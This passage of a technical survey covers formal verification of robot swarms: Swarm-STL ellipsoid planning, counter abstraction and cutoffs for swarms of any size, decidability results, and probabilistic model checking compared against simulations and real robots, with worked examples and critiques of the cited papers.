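
A swarm can sometimes follow an affine motion without a central computer. In *Experimental Evaluation of Continuum Deformation with a Five Quadrotor Team* (2018), leaders form a triangle and each follower communicates with three neighbours. An affine transformation preserves a follower's position relative to these neighbours. For example, a follower that starts at their centroid should always be at their centroid. Each follower can therefore find its place from local messages, but the swarm still needs a safety margin for delays and tracking errors.

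### Several swarms in ellipsoids

The swarms that Cheng and colleagues plan for with Swarm-STL can split the work, with one group going to each site. They represent each group by its centroid p̄ and an ellipsoid, which contains all points p with

(p − p̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (p − p̄) ≤ 1

The matrix Σ sets the ellipsoid's size, shape and orientation. If Σ is the identity matrix, the ellipsoid is a ball of radius 1.

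Suppose an agent meets a condition when F · p + g ≥ 0, for example when it is on the correct side of a wall. The smallest value of this expression over the ellipsoid is

F · p̄ + g − √(FᵀΣF)

If this minimum is non-negative, every agent inside the ellipsoid meets the condition. The predicate "at least 20 agents meet it" is then true if the group has at least 20 members. A group of that size is sufficient but not necessary, because two groups of ten could also provide the 20 agents.

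A group's centroid travels along straight segments, and the ellipsoid keeps its shape on each one. The minimum therefore changes linearly along a segment, so checking both ends covers every point in between. An extra margin allows the centroid to deviate from the line by up to η.

Cheng and colleagues keep two groups apart by comparing the midpoints of the groups' segments, allowing for the segments' lengths and the ellipsoids' longest half-axes. Their printed formula for the second midpoint has a minus sign where it should have a plus. If the second group hovers, the formula puts its "midpoint" at the origin, wherever the group is, so two groups hovering in the same place far from the origin would pass the check. The proof works with a plus sign, so the minus is probably a misprint.

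Their main result, Theorem 1, guarantees the original specification for all agents under three conditions:

- The ellipsoids satisfy the rewritten specification.
- Any two agents in the same group stay at least ζ apart.
- Every agent stays inside its group's ellipsoid.

Only the condition on the rewritten specification concerns the swarm's position and shape. The ellipsoid that summarizes the swarm can be far from every wall while two agents inside it collide or an agent outside it hits a wall. The controllers therefore have to separately keep the agents apart and keep them inside the ellipsoid.

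Cheng and colleagues do this by giving all agents in a group the same acceleration. The agents start each segment at rest, so their velocities remain equal and their relative positions stay fixed. If they are far enough apart and inside the ellipsoid at the start of a segment, they still are at the end.

Between segments, the agents rearrange themselves to fit the next ellipsoid. Cheng and colleagues assume that this is safe, but their planner does require each ellipsoid to have more volume than all the agents together, counting each agent as a ball of radius ζ. This guarantees room for all the agents to be at least ζ apart. If we keep adding agents at that spacing until no more fit, every point of the ellipsoid is within ζ of an agent. The balls then cover the ellipsoid, so there must be more of them than the group has members.

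But agents can still hit an obstacle on their way into the new ellipsoid, even if it has room for them. Suppose a group changes from a tall ellipse to a wide one, both centred at the origin with half-axes of 2 and 0.5 metres. An agent that drives straight from (0, 2) to (2, 0) passes through (1, 1), which is outside both ellipses. The agent would hit a pillar centred there with a radius of 0.3 metres, even though the pillar touches neither ellipse.

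Collision avoidance is harder to guarantee when robots can rearrange themselves as they travel. *Assignment-Free Swarm Navigation via Adaptive Target-Field Planning and Mean-Shift Exploration* (2026) plans a shape for the swarm and lets the robots fill it without assigned places. This worked in simulations with 10 to 100 robots, but the planned shape does not guarantee that robots avoid one another or obstacles. The paper leaves that guarantee to future work.

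### Run times

In the first Swarm-STL benchmark, five agents had to visit two regions and avoid a third. Planning took 0.52 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for a single agent with an existing planner. In another scenario, four groups of 20, 5, 15 and 30 agents had to pass through a narrow door and reach sites that required 20, 5, 25 and 10 agents. The planner found the only assignment of groups to sites that meets these requirements.

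For a timed comparison, Cheng and colleagues fixed the destinations and increased the number of agents from four to eight, always in four groups. The existing planner computed a separate path for each agent:

| Agents | Swarm-STL | Separate paths |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43.1 s | 0.6 s |
| 5 | 44.7 s | 26.2 s |
| 6 | 37.8 s | 140.9 s |
| 7 | 40.6 s | over 900 s |
| 8 | 35.6 s | over 900 s |

Swarm-STL maximised the safety margin, while the existing planner used a fixed margin and minimised the completion time. Given the same problem as the planner, Swarm-STL took only 0.42 seconds for four groups. Its run time depends on the number of groups, so it would lose its advantage if every agent had its own destination.

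### When a predicate is negated

Swarm-STL expresses upper limits on the number of agents in a zone as negated predicates. Theorem 1 fails for these limits because its proof conflates two statements about the ellipsoid.

In the rewritten specification, a predicate is false for a group if its minimum over the group's ellipsoid is negative. The proof then concludes that every agent in the group violates the condition. But a negative minimum shows only that some point of the ellipsoid violates the condition, and there may be no agent at that point.

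Suppose the zone is everything with x ≥ 0, and four robots are at (1.5, 0), (0.5, 1), (0.5, −1) and (−0.5, 0). Their centroid is (0.5, 0), and a disc of radius 1 around it encloses them. The disc extends outside the zone to x = −0.5, so under the rewritten specification "at least three robots in the zone" is false and the limit of two is satisfied, even though the first three robots are in the zone. All three conditions of Theorem 1 can therefore hold while the swarm exceeds its limit.

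The correct test for a negated predicate uses the largest value over the ellipsoid:

F · p̄ + g + √(FᵀΣF) < 0

If this holds, no agent in the group meets the condition. In the example the maximum is 1.5, so the test does not pass.

Cheng and colleagues' planner already uses this maximum in its constraints for negated predicates, with an allowance for tracking error. It would reject the example, so the mistake in the proof does not make its plans unsafe. The constraints permit a maximum of exactly zero, so an agent could sit on the zone's boundary and count as inside, but any positive safety margin prevents this.

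Because of this mistake, anyone who uses Theorem 1 itself to verify a trajectory from another source could pass an unsafe one. Replacing the minimum with the maximum for negated predicates restores soundness but causes more false alarms. If an ellipsoid straddles the zone's boundary, the minimum over it is negative and the maximum is positive. The ellipsoid alone is then not enough to determine whether two or three robots are in the zone.

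## Can counting agents by state verify a swarm of any size?

Searching the 66 count vectors of a ten-drone swarm proves nothing about a swarm of eleven. But the drones' rules do not depend on the swarm's size, so a single proof might cover every size.

### Exact counts and capped counts

Exact counts can describe swarms of all sizes in one model. Each state of the model is a vector of counts, and each kind of move adds a fixed vector to it. A take-off adds (−1, 1, 0) to the numbers of drones charging, travelling and inspecting, whether there are ten drones or ten thousand. Such a model is called a vector addition system if it allows any move that leaves no count negative. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (Roupin, 2026) reports that German and Sistla used this connection in 1992 to verify any number of agents that interact in pairs.

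The two-permit version of the bridge inspection fits this pattern if free permits are the fourth count. Taking a permit adds (0, −1, 1, −1) to the counts, and returning it adds (0, 1, −1, 1). These moves, like take-offs and landings, leave the sum of inspecting drones and free permits unchanged. That sum starts at two and no count can be negative, so at most two drones inspect at once, however many drones there are.

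Finding such a conserved sum takes some insight. General algorithms exist, but deciding whether a vector addition system can reach a state with at least three drones inspecting can take memory exponential in the size of the model. Deciding whether it can reach one exact vector is harder still, with a complexity given by the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponentials.

The rule "start only if fewer than two others are inspecting" cannot be expressed in a vector addition system, because it requires a count to be below a limit. Capped counts can handle it. If the summary records each of the three counts as 0, 1, 2 or "3 or more", then 4³ = 64 summaries cover swarms of every size. If the drones act one at a time, a search never reaches any of the 16 summaries with "3 or more" inspecting, which proves that at most two drones inspect at once in a swarm of any size.

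The cap has to suit the constraint. With a cap at "2 or more", the summary would not distinguish two inspecting drones from three, and the search would raise a false alarm. Even a suitable cap loses information. When a drone leaves a group of "3 or more", the abstract model has to allow both 2 and "3 or more" as the new count. If the drones leave their chargers for good at the end of a mission, the number of charging drones in a real swarm eventually reaches zero, but the abstract count can stay at "3 or more" forever, which would cause a false alarm about liveness.

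The boundaries can also depend on the size of the swarm. In the broadcast algorithms that John and colleagues verified, up to t processes may be faulty, so if a process receives the same message from t + 1 others, at least one of them works correctly. The summary therefore uses intervals with boundaries such as t + 1, whatever the value of t.

### No program can decide every case

A program can check a swarm of any single size by searching all its joint states. But Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no program can determine, for every possible system, whether a property holds at all sizes.

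No method can verify every swarm design at all sizes, because a swarm can serve as a computer's memory. Suppose someone designs agents to run a given program together, each storing a small part of its data, and to collide if the program finishes. A program that finishes uses a finite amount of memory, so a large enough swarm will have a collision. If the program runs forever, no swarm has a collision, because a swarm that runs out of memory stops. A verifier for all sizes could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which is known to be impossible. John and colleagues note that the problem remains undecidable even for agents with a fixed number of local states that sit in a ring and pass around a single token.

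Restrictions on communication can make the problem decidable. Roupin studies swarms of any number of identical agents that share counters. The counters start at zero, and the agents can raise them, lower them and test them for zero. In general, it is undecidable whether a swarm of some size can bring an agent into a given local state. The problem becomes decidable in polynomial time if there is only one counter or if the agents cannot test for zero.

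Without tests for zero, the problem is much easier for an unlimited number of agents than for a single agent, where solving it can take exponential memory. If one agent can reach a point where it raises a counter, others can follow and raise it as high as necessary. A program then only has to find which local states agents can reach and which counters they can raise. This shortcut fails for the drones because their permit counter starts at two, and taking and returning permits never produces a third.

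*Parametric disjunctive timed networks* (2025) describes processes that each have a clock and can check whether another process is in a given location. With one clock per process and one unknown timing constant, a reachability question is undecidable for any fixed number of processes from three up, but decidable when the number is left open.

### Robots on a ring of any size

The surroundings can vary in size too. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) studies whether a fixed number of robots can collide on a ring with any number of places. The robots have no memory and cannot send messages. Each looks at the distances between the robots around the ring, then stays or moves one place.

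For robots on a ring, safety is undecidable if a robot can look, wait while others move and then act on its outdated view. The proof uses 42 robots, whose positions encode the counters and current instruction of a simple computer. Safety is decidable if the robots that act in a given step all look and move together.

If the robots may start from any collision-free formation, checking a single step is enough, because the formation just before a run's first collision is also a permitted start. Sangnier and colleagues write a formula about whole numbers which states that the current positions are allowed and the next ones are not. The size of the ring is one of the unknowns, and they give the formula to an automatic solver. If the starting formation is prescribed instead, safety is undecidable in every timing mode.

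The solver proved a published algorithm for three robots safe on all rings with more than ten places. For a related algorithm, the team checked one ring size for each number of robots. Six robots were safe, but 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 12 robots could collide, and only the failure with five was already known. The check for eleven robots had not finished after ten minutes. The paper's example formula for a collision only tests whether two robots share a place, so it would miss two neighbours swapping places in one step.

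### Three named drones and a set for the rest

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) combines a composed model with an abstraction map. If a property concerns m distinct agents, the model keeps m agents in full and replaces the others with one abstract agent, whose state is the set of local states that at least one of the replaced agents occupies. All agents are alike, so it does not matter which m the model keeps.

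An agent can act alone or together with the environment, or all agents and the environment can act at once. When one of the unnamed agents moves, the set does not show whether any others remain in its old state, so the abstract agent has two versions of each such action. Suppose the set is {charging} and a drone takes off. In the growing version, at least one other drone is still charging, and the set becomes {charging, travelling}. In the shrinking version, no drone is still charging, and the set becomes {travelling}.

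The soundness proof checks the step condition case by case. If a named agent or the environment moves by itself, or the two move together, the abstract model makes the same move. If an unnamed agent moves, the abstract model matches it with the shrinking version if the agent was alone in its local state and with the growing version otherwise. If all agents act at once, the abstract model replaces every local state in the set with its successor. Every run of the swarm therefore has a matching abstract run. The proof does not depend on the number of unnamed agents, so a property that holds in the abstract model holds for every swarm with more than m agents.

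Kouvaros and Lomuscio conclude that the property then holds at any size, but a swarm of exactly m agents needs its own check. Suppose there is one key, and an alarm goes off only when all agents hold a key. A single agent can set it off, but two or more cannot. The abstract model with one named agent satisfies the property that the alarm never goes off, although a swarm of one violates it.

The property "no three distinct drones inspect at once" involves three agents, which have 3³ = 27 combinations of local states. The abstract agent's state is one of 2³ − 1 = 7 non-empty sets of local states. Together they have at most 27 × 7 = 189 combinations, or 567 with the server's three possible states (zero, one or two free permits).

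But the check raises a false alarm, because the set does not record how many unnamed drones are inspecting. After all the drones involved have taken off, the following can happen in the abstract model:

1. An unnamed drone takes a permit and returns it. The model uses the growing version of the return, so "inspecting" stays in the set although nobody is left there.
2. Two named drones take both permits.
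3. The non-existent inspecting drone returns a permit.
4. The remaining named drone takes it, and three named drones are inspecting.

A different protocol avoids the problem by letting drones take permits one by one but stop inspecting only when the server recalls all of them at once. A recall removes "inspecting" from the set and restores both permits, so no phantom drone can return a permit. Between recalls, drones take at most two permits. The abstract model therefore satisfies the limit, which proves it for every swarm of more than three drones. A swarm of exactly three is easy to check separately.

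### Cutoffs

When the abstract model violates the property, a swarm of some size may violate it too. Kouvaros and Lomuscio then look for a cutoff c, a size from which the verdict no longer changes. If they find one, checking the swarms from m to c agents determines the verdict for all sizes.

Their test compares a concrete swarm of c agents with an abstract model of c − 1 named agents and the abstract agent. Whenever the abstract model can reach a point where one of the m agents in the property acts, the concrete swarm must be able to reproduce this with those agents in the same local states. This ensures that the abstraction adds no relevant behaviour.

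Larger swarms must also be able to do everything that c agents can. Extra agents could prevent this by blocking an action that every agent must take part in, as in the example with the key. The test therefore requires that any extra agents can wait in some local state and join one of the c agents in time for each joint action. If c passes, it is a cutoff; otherwise, the program tries the next size.

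This search may never end, because some swarms have no cutoff and the test can miss a cutoff that exists. The drones with individually returned permits fail the test at every size, because the abstract model always has a run with three named drones inspecting. The program would search forever, even though the limit holds for swarms of every size.

A more restricted class of systems always has a cutoff. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) covers this class, in which agents act either alone or all together and have no separate environment to share. Any extra agent can copy one named in the property, so it never blocks a joint action, and the cutoff is the number of agents in the property. In one example, robots with faulty sensors are each on their own track, and the property is that when a robot halts, it knows that every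 other robot is in the goal region. This property involves two robots, and checking two took less than 0.1 seconds, while a direct check of 90 reached the one-hour time limit. But this class excludes the drones' server, because a drone cannot take a permit from it without involving the whole swarm.

### The alpha algorithm with any number of robots

In the alpha algorithm, robots turn back when they have fewer than α neighbours in range. Dixon and colleagues showed that three robots running it can fail to stay connected. Kouvaros and Lomuscio then used the 2015 method to determine whether adding robots would prevent this.

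The experiment used a 5 × 5 grid that wraps round and a radio range of one square. All robots started in the same square and moved in step. The property required every robot to know that it would be connected again and again. The abstract model with one named robot did not satisfy this property. The search for a cutoff then took about nine minutes and returned three. A swarm of three robots does not satisfy the property, so no swarm of three or more does.

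| Robots | Reported joint states | Time | Property holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 423 | 1 s | no |
| 3 (cutoff) | 177,243 | 15 s | no |
| 5 | 2.76 × 10³⁴ | 197 s | no |
| 7 | not reported | timeout | no verdict from this check |

The direct check timed out at seven robots, but the cutoff had already settled that case.

The failing run is the one Dixon and colleagues found earlier, in which a lone robot follows a connected pair forever without catching up. Adding robots does not prevent this failure, because any number of them can drive along with the pair.

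The paper gives α as 2, but two robots could then never be connected, because each has at most one neighbour. This contradicts the paper's report that the property holds for two robots. That result and the failing run are both consistent with α = 1. With four or more robots, the same kind of run also fails for α = 2, because the group that the lone robot follows then has at least three members.

The reported number of joint states for five robots is also implausibly high. The paper describes a robot with at most 25 positions, five values for its direction, two modes, two connection states and eight phases. That gives at most 4,000 local states per robot and about 10¹⁸ combinations for five robots. The environment adds little because it only counts robots per square. Neither problem affects the argument that the failure extends to larger swarms.

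### When occupancy is enough

In some systems, knowing which local states are occupied is enough for an exact verdict. Eichler, Jacobs and Weil-Kennedy (2024), in *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Precise (0,1)-Counter Abstraction*, proved this for agents that communicate in any of these ways:

- They broadcast messages that any receiver may miss.
- They make a move only if some other agent is in a certain local state.
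- They all respond to the same signal at once.
- They read or write shared variables, but cannot do both in one step.

In all these systems, additional agents can copy others. If one agent can move from one local state to another, any additional agents in the first state can make the same move.

A false alarm usually arises because a summary merges two real states, one that the swarm can reach and one from which the next step is possible. Here, both states have the same occupied local states, so adding enough agents turns them into the same larger state. Copying ensures that a larger swarm can reach that state and take the next step from it. By induction, every abstract run corresponds to a real run of some swarm, so safety checks give no false alarms.

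Suppose a drone may start inspecting only while another is travelling and can relay its signals. The safety constraint is that no drone inspects unless another is travelling. Starting from {charging}, the search can reach {travelling}, then {travelling, inspecting} and finally {charging, inspecting}, which breaks the constraint. This violation can occur in an actual swarm of two drones if both take off, one starts inspecting, and the other flies home.

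Copying also means that if one drone can ever inspect, some swarm has three drones inspecting at once. Identical drones therefore cannot enforce a limit of two at every swarm size if they coordinate only through broadcasts that any of them may miss. Permits can enforce the limit because a drone takes one in an indivisible step with the server, and no other drone can copy that step once the permits have run out. Eichler and colleagues point out that their abstraction is not exact for such pairwise interactions, or for broadcasts that always arrive.

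If each agent has q local states and a controller has k, there are at most k · 2^q summaries. Deciding whether a violation is reachable is PSPACE-complete, so it probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Searching backwards from a violation

The method in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* starts from a formula for the violation and repeatedly computes which states could come one step earlier, without using caps or cutoffs. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula has a solution, checks whether the search has reached a starting state or stopped finding new states.

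For the drones with individually returned permits, the violation is that three different drones are inspecting. The formula leaves all other drones open, so it covers every swarm size. Working backwards gives these situations:

- Three drones are inspecting.
- Two drones are inspecting, a third is elsewhere, and at least one permit is free.
- One drone is inspecting, two others are elsewhere, and both permits are free.

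Searching further back adds no new situations. Every situation found has at least one drone inspecting, but the swarm starts with none, so the limit holds for any number of drones. In effect, the search has found that the number of inspecting drones plus free permits must never exceed two. It proves the limit without the false alarm that the set of occupied states caused.

The paper distinguishes two timing modes. In the interleaved mode, any group of agents may act together while the others do nothing. Every verdict in this mode is correct, and the search finds a violation if one exists. The search is also guaranteed to end if no condition in the rules or in the violation directly compares the variables of two different agents. In the concurrent mode, every agent that can act must do so. The solver cannot fully enforce this, so some agents may drop out of the model's runs. A verdict of "safe"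 is still reliable, but a reported violation may be a false alarm.

The number of agents can affect whether a defence works. In one example, robots attack a position through one of two waypoints. A cannon can block one waypoint and fire at the other, where each shot hits at least one robot. With good play, the cannon stops a single attacker, but in interleaved mode two attackers may get through if they reach the waypoint together. In concurrent mode, each shot hits every robot at the waypoint, so the same defence is safe.

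When the cannon could act arbitrarily, the tool found a successful attack in 2.7 seconds on a laptop. The number of attackers was unlimited, but adding types of attacker required much more computation. The tool called the solver more than 800,000 times with three types and about four million times with four. Forcing the cannon and the robots to take turns also slowed verification, although it restricts what they can do.

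### When the neighbours matter

Counts do not record which agents are next to each other, so when agents in a line or a tree communicate only with their neighbours, two arrangements with the same counts can behave differently. *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (2026) notes that safety is undecidable even for agents in a line that interact in pairs. Safety becomes decidable if the number of communication phases is limited, but the problem is EXPSPACE-complete even for a fixed number of phases, so it can take exponential memory.

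*Counting Abstraction for the Verification of Structured Parameterized Networks* (Bozga, Iosif and colleagues, 2025) describes the permitted networks with a grammar, a set of rules for building larger networks from smaller ones. Bozga and colleagues derive a finite set of Petri nets from the grammar. These nets, which are equivalent to vector addition systems, count the agents in each local state. They over-approximate networks of all sizes, so false alarms are possible. For a restricted class of networks, Bozga and colleagues show that it is decidable whether a violation can occur, although the known algorithm can take doubly exponential time.

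Some distributed algorithms run in numbered rounds, so they have infinitely many states even with a fixed number of processes. *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (2026) counts processes and messages only for the recent rounds that can still affect later behavior. With a fixed number of processes, only the current round number can then grow without limit. If the number of processes is not fixed, the counts can also grow without limit, and the verifier still needs a method that works for every number of processes.

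### Counting in requirements and plans

*Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* (Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay, 2018) uses a language that puts robot counts in the requirement itself. In this language, [φ, m] means that at least m robots satisfy φ, where φ can describe a single robot's behaviour over time. The drones' limit is written "always not [inspecting, 3]".

The position of the number changes what a property requires. "Again and again, [inspecting, 2]" requires two drones to inspect at the same moment, repeatedly. "[Again and again inspecting, 2]" requires two drones that each keep returning to inspect, but not necessarily at the same time.

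Sahin and colleagues use this language to plan for a given number of robots, not to verify swarms of every size, so adding a robot would require a new plan. Their program turns the requirement into linear constraints on integers and searches for a path for each robot. If the robots follow these paths in step, they are guaranteed to meet the requirement. For identical robots and a simpler language, in which φ can only describe a robot's current state, the method scales to hundreds of robots.

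Robots that get out of step can break a requirement even if each follows its path exactly. If one drone is meant to stop inspecting just as another starts, a delay of one step can leave three drones inspecting at once instead of two. Sahin and colleagues therefore also compute plans that work as long as no robot gets more than a chosen number of steps ahead of any other. They describe this version as sound but only partially complete, so it may miss a plan that exists.

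## How well do probabilistic models of the whole swarm match simulations and real robots?

The methods so far check whether a violation can happen at all. If robots move at random, it often can, so a designer also needs to know how likely it is. Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each transition and computes the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

### Two robots and a narrow zone

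A probabilistic state machine lists a robot's local states and the probability of each move between them. Suppose that at each step, a robot outside a fire exit's buffer zone enters the zone with probability 0.1, and a robot inside leaves with probability 0.5. Two robots start outside and move independently at every step. The safety constraint is that they are never in the zone together.

The pair has four joint states. A population model replaces them with the number of robots in the zone, which is 0, 1 or 2. The two joint states with one robot inside have the same probability of leading to any given count, so merging them does not change any result.

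| In the zone now | 0 next | 1 next | 2 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

For example, one robot in the zone becomes two if it stays and the other enters, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Let a(t) be the probability of a violation within t steps if the zone is empty now, and b(t) the same probability if one robot is inside. Both are zero for t = 0, and then

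a(t + 1) = 0.81 a(t) + 0.18 b(t) + 0.01

b(t + 1) = 0.45 a(t) + 0.50 b(t) + 0.05

If the zone starts empty, the chance of a violation is 1% after one step, 2.7% after two, 18% after ten and 88% after a hundred. PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, does such calculations for models with millions of states.

A model that takes less computation tracks only the average number of robots in each state. If the zone is empty, an average of 0.2 robots enter it per step. If the model rounds this to a whole number, the zone stays empty forever and the calculated probability of a violation is zero.

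### Foraging swarms

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* (Konur, Dixon and Fisher, 2010) uses rounded averages of this kind for swarms of 100 to 500 robots that collect food. At any time, each robot is searching, grabbing, depositing food, going home without food or resting. In each step, a robot trying to grab food succeeds with probability 0.8 and loses sight of it with probability 0.1. Depositing, going home and resting each take 50 seconds, and a robot gives up searching or grabbing after 50 seconds.

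These time limits make exact counting impractical. The model has to record how long each robot has been in its state. With one-second steps, this gives each robot 250 local states and a swarm of a hundred robots more than 10⁸⁰ count vectors. Konur and colleagues therefore wrote difference equations, which compute the number of robots in each state from the numbers one step earlier.

The properties concern the swarm's energy and its division of labour. The swarm starts with 2 million units of energy. At each step it uses 50 units for every robot that is searching or grabbing, 4 for every robot going home and 2 for every resting robot. It gains 250 units for each item delivered.

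| Property | Robots | Varied or changing parameter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| energy stays at or above its starting value from second 2,000 to 10,000 | 100–500 | chance of finding food, from 0 to 1 | 0.59 |
| energy never falls below 1.9 million | 100–500 | chance of finding food falls by 0.1 every 1,000 seconds | holds |
| energy exceeds 3 million at some time and at the end | 100–500 | same | 0.31 |
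| at least ten robots are searching after second 2,000 | 100–200 | how strongly successful trips encourage resting robots to search | 0.99 |

The difference equations are deterministic once their parameters are fixed, so the value of 0.59 appears to be the share of parameter settings for which the property holds, rather than the chance that a particular swarm keeps its energy. "All possible runs" would then mean one averaged run per setting, without the random variation around it. That variation can matter. If each of 100 independent robots is searching with probability 0.15, the average number searching is 15, but at any given moment there is a 5.5% chance that fewer than ten are searching.

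Rounding may have affected the energy results too. In simulations with 100 robots, the swarm gained energy if the chance of finding food, γ, was above 0.5 and lost energy if it was below. Without rounding, a delivery takes an average of 1.125/γ steps of searching, 1.25 of grabbing and 50 of resting. It uses 56.25/γ + 162.5 units of energy and yields 250, so the swarm would break even at γ ≈ 0.64. If robots reach food one at a time, a 0.1 chance of losing it rounds to no losses, which makes foraging appear to gain more energy than it does.

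Konur, Dixon and Fisher (2012) continued this work in *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking*. Dixon's *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms* lists further scenarios, including one in which the chance of finding food depends on how many robots are foraging. Another replaces all time limits with probabilities, so the model no longer has to record how long a robot has been in its state. With the parameters of the original foraging study, which was by other researchers, the results were similar to that study's. Neither comparison involves safety, because the models leave out collision avoidance.

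### Identical robots that mix well

A population model assumes that all robots in the same local state behave alike. It also assumes that encounters are well mixed, so a robot's chance of meeting food or another robot depends at most on how many there are, not on where they are. In the model, a searching robot next to a piece of food is no more likely to find it than one far away.

Errors in these assumptions can make a swarm look safer or more dangerous than it is. In the two-robot example, if one robot enters the zone with probability 0.2 and the other never does, the average probability is still 0.1, but they are never in the zone together. If a blocked aisle instead pushes both robots into the zone at once with probability 0.1, the chance of a violation in the first step is 10% rather than 1%.

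Counting the robots at each place keeps some of the spatial information. Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt did this in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming* for small aircraft that search for a person on the ground. The aircraft fly along a grid with junctions 100 metres apart. Some wait at a junction and broadcast a level of virtual pheromone, which makes later aircraft more likely to come that way. With five aircraft, the chance of reaching a given junction within 30 minutes ranged from 4% to 98%, depending on the junction.

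Gainer and colleagues compared their model with an earlier, more detailed simulation for swarms of 5 to 20 aircraft. The average chances of finding the person agreed closely, although the gaps were larger for 5, 9, 10 and 16 aircraft. PRISM could search the whole model only for swarms of up to seven aircraft, so it sampled runs of the model for larger swarms.

The good match covers only the search for the person. In the earlier simulation, 195 of 7,500 aircraft (2.6%) collided. Gainer and colleagues considered this low enough to assume that aircraft never collide, so their model cannot be used to estimate collision risk.

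### Upper bounds for swarms of any size

In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano add probabilities to Kouvaros and Lomuscio's abstraction, which models a few agents in full and records only which local states the others occupy. The paper extends Lomuscio and Pirovano's 2019 method, from *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, to swarms with several types of agent.

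Their models are Markov decision processes, in which a scheduler chooses which agent acts and what it does, and chance determines the outcome. When an unnamed agent leaves a local state in the abstract model, the scheduler also chooses whether any other agents remain there. The model checker computes the probability of a violation under the worst scheduler.

This probability is an upper bound for every larger swarm, and the program checks the smallest swarms separately. To prove the bound, Lomuscio and Pirovano turn any scheduler for a real swarm into one for the abstract model. The new scheduler makes each choice as often as the original would, averaged over all the real runs that look the same in the abstract model. Each abstract run then has the same probability as all its corresponding real runs combined. The abstract model can therefore reproduce any risk in a real swarm, but it may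 also allow schedulers that no real swarm could follow. A bound of 20% thus proves that the risk is at most 20%, but the true risk could be as low as 1%.

In one test, any number of agents transmit messages while others jam their channels. The chance that fewer than six messages get through in 25 rounds is at most 19.35%. This equals the chance of at most five successes in 25 attempts when each succeeds with probability 0.3, as on a jammed channel. A single transmitter facing enough jammers comes close to this case, so the bound is about as tight as it can be.

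For robots on a track, the upper bound on the risk of stopping in the wrong place was 100%. Robots with position sensors should stop between positions 19 and 21 and signal those without sensors to stop too. A robot with a sensor stops when it reads at least 20, but the reading can be up to two positions too high or too low. At position 18, the sensor reads 20 with probability 0.2. If n robots each take one reading there, the chance that at least one stops too early is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% for one robot and 79% for seven. This chance approaches 100% as the swarm grows, so no upper bound below 100% holds for all swarm sizes, but a bound of 100% gives no information about the risk for seven robots.

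The meaning of a bound also depends on how the model counts time. In a foraging test, the abstract model had 766,977 states and took about 255 seconds to build. It gave an upper bound of 90% on the probability of delivering food in fewer than ten steps. But each step is a single action by one agent, so a hundred robots acting in parallel could use up ten steps almost immediately. *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, by Lomuscio and Pirovano, presents an earlier method that is better suited to such deadlines because agents act in synchronous rounds. A designer would also usually want a lower bound on the probability of success, rather than the upper bound found here.

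### The cloakroom in simulation and reality

Abeywickrama and colleagues compared a population model of their cloakroom swarm with two simulators and five real robots. A robot can be searching for a carrier, picking it up or dropping it off, and each of these three states has a matching state for avoiding collisions.

They also wrote difference equations for the average number of robots in each state, but they used simulation records to build the model they checked with PRISM. For the simple simulator, they took one sample per second over 200 seconds, averaged the samples over 1,000 runs and sorted the probabilities of the robots' states into five levels. They used data from ten runs of the detailed simulator to build a second model of the fire exit. They checked about 55 properties, including the chance of a robot entering the red zone within a given time.

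All levels agreed that the swarm violates the fire-exit requirement, but they differed in how long the violations lasted:

| Average time in 200 seconds | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| a robot in the red zone | 14 s | 46 s | 73 s |
| more than one robot in the amber zone | not reported | 11 s | 44 s |
| a single robot in the amber zone | not reported | 31 s | 80 s |

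The 14 seconds in the table come from the first model's 14 one-second states in which a robot is in the red zone. The second model has 46 such states, and the detailed simulator's average is 46 seconds. Checking the second model therefore reproduced a number that had been built into it, so its agreement with the simulator is not independent evidence.

Violations in the red zone lasted longer at each more realistic level. The zone was clear 77% of the time in the detailed simulator but about 64% of the time with the real robots, so a requirement to keep it clear at least 70% of the time would be met in the simulator but not with the robots.

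The real robots ran the same code as the detailed simulation, so the gap could come from physical effects, sensing errors or chance, but not from differences in the program. There were only five real runs, and the paper gives averages without confidence intervals. The camera system also lost track of robots, especially when they were under carriers. It had positions for only 79% to 90% of the recorded time, with one gap of 22.8 seconds.

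The amber figures for the detailed simulator also conflict with the red figure. A robot in the red zone is supposed to count against the amber requirement too, so the time with at least one robot in the amber zone should be no shorter than the 46 seconds in the red zone. But the two amber figures add up to only 42 seconds. Either they follow a different counting rule, or the red figure adds up the times of several robots.

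The assumption of good mixing is also far from accurate in the cloakroom. The red zone covers about 11% of the floor. If the five robots were spread independently and evenly over the room, at least one would be in the red zone for about 91 of the 200 seconds. Both measured times are shorter, at least partly because the robots start along the opposite wall and need time to cross the room.

The study was more useful for finding design faults than for predicting times:

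- In the simple simulator, robots spent more time avoiding collisions than working, which could leave them dodging one another indefinitely. The team planned to add random time limits to the avoidance states.
- Robots originally went straight from picking up a carrier to searching again. After the verification engineers pointed this out, the designers added a separate state for dropping it off.
- To keep robots away from the fire exit, the team suggested marking it with a Bluetooth beacon. They also proposed spreading the robots out more, because the simple simulation violated the limit on stationary robots.

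The tests with real robots covered only the fire exit, so there is no physical check of the limit on stationary robots.

### Transitions that nobody observed

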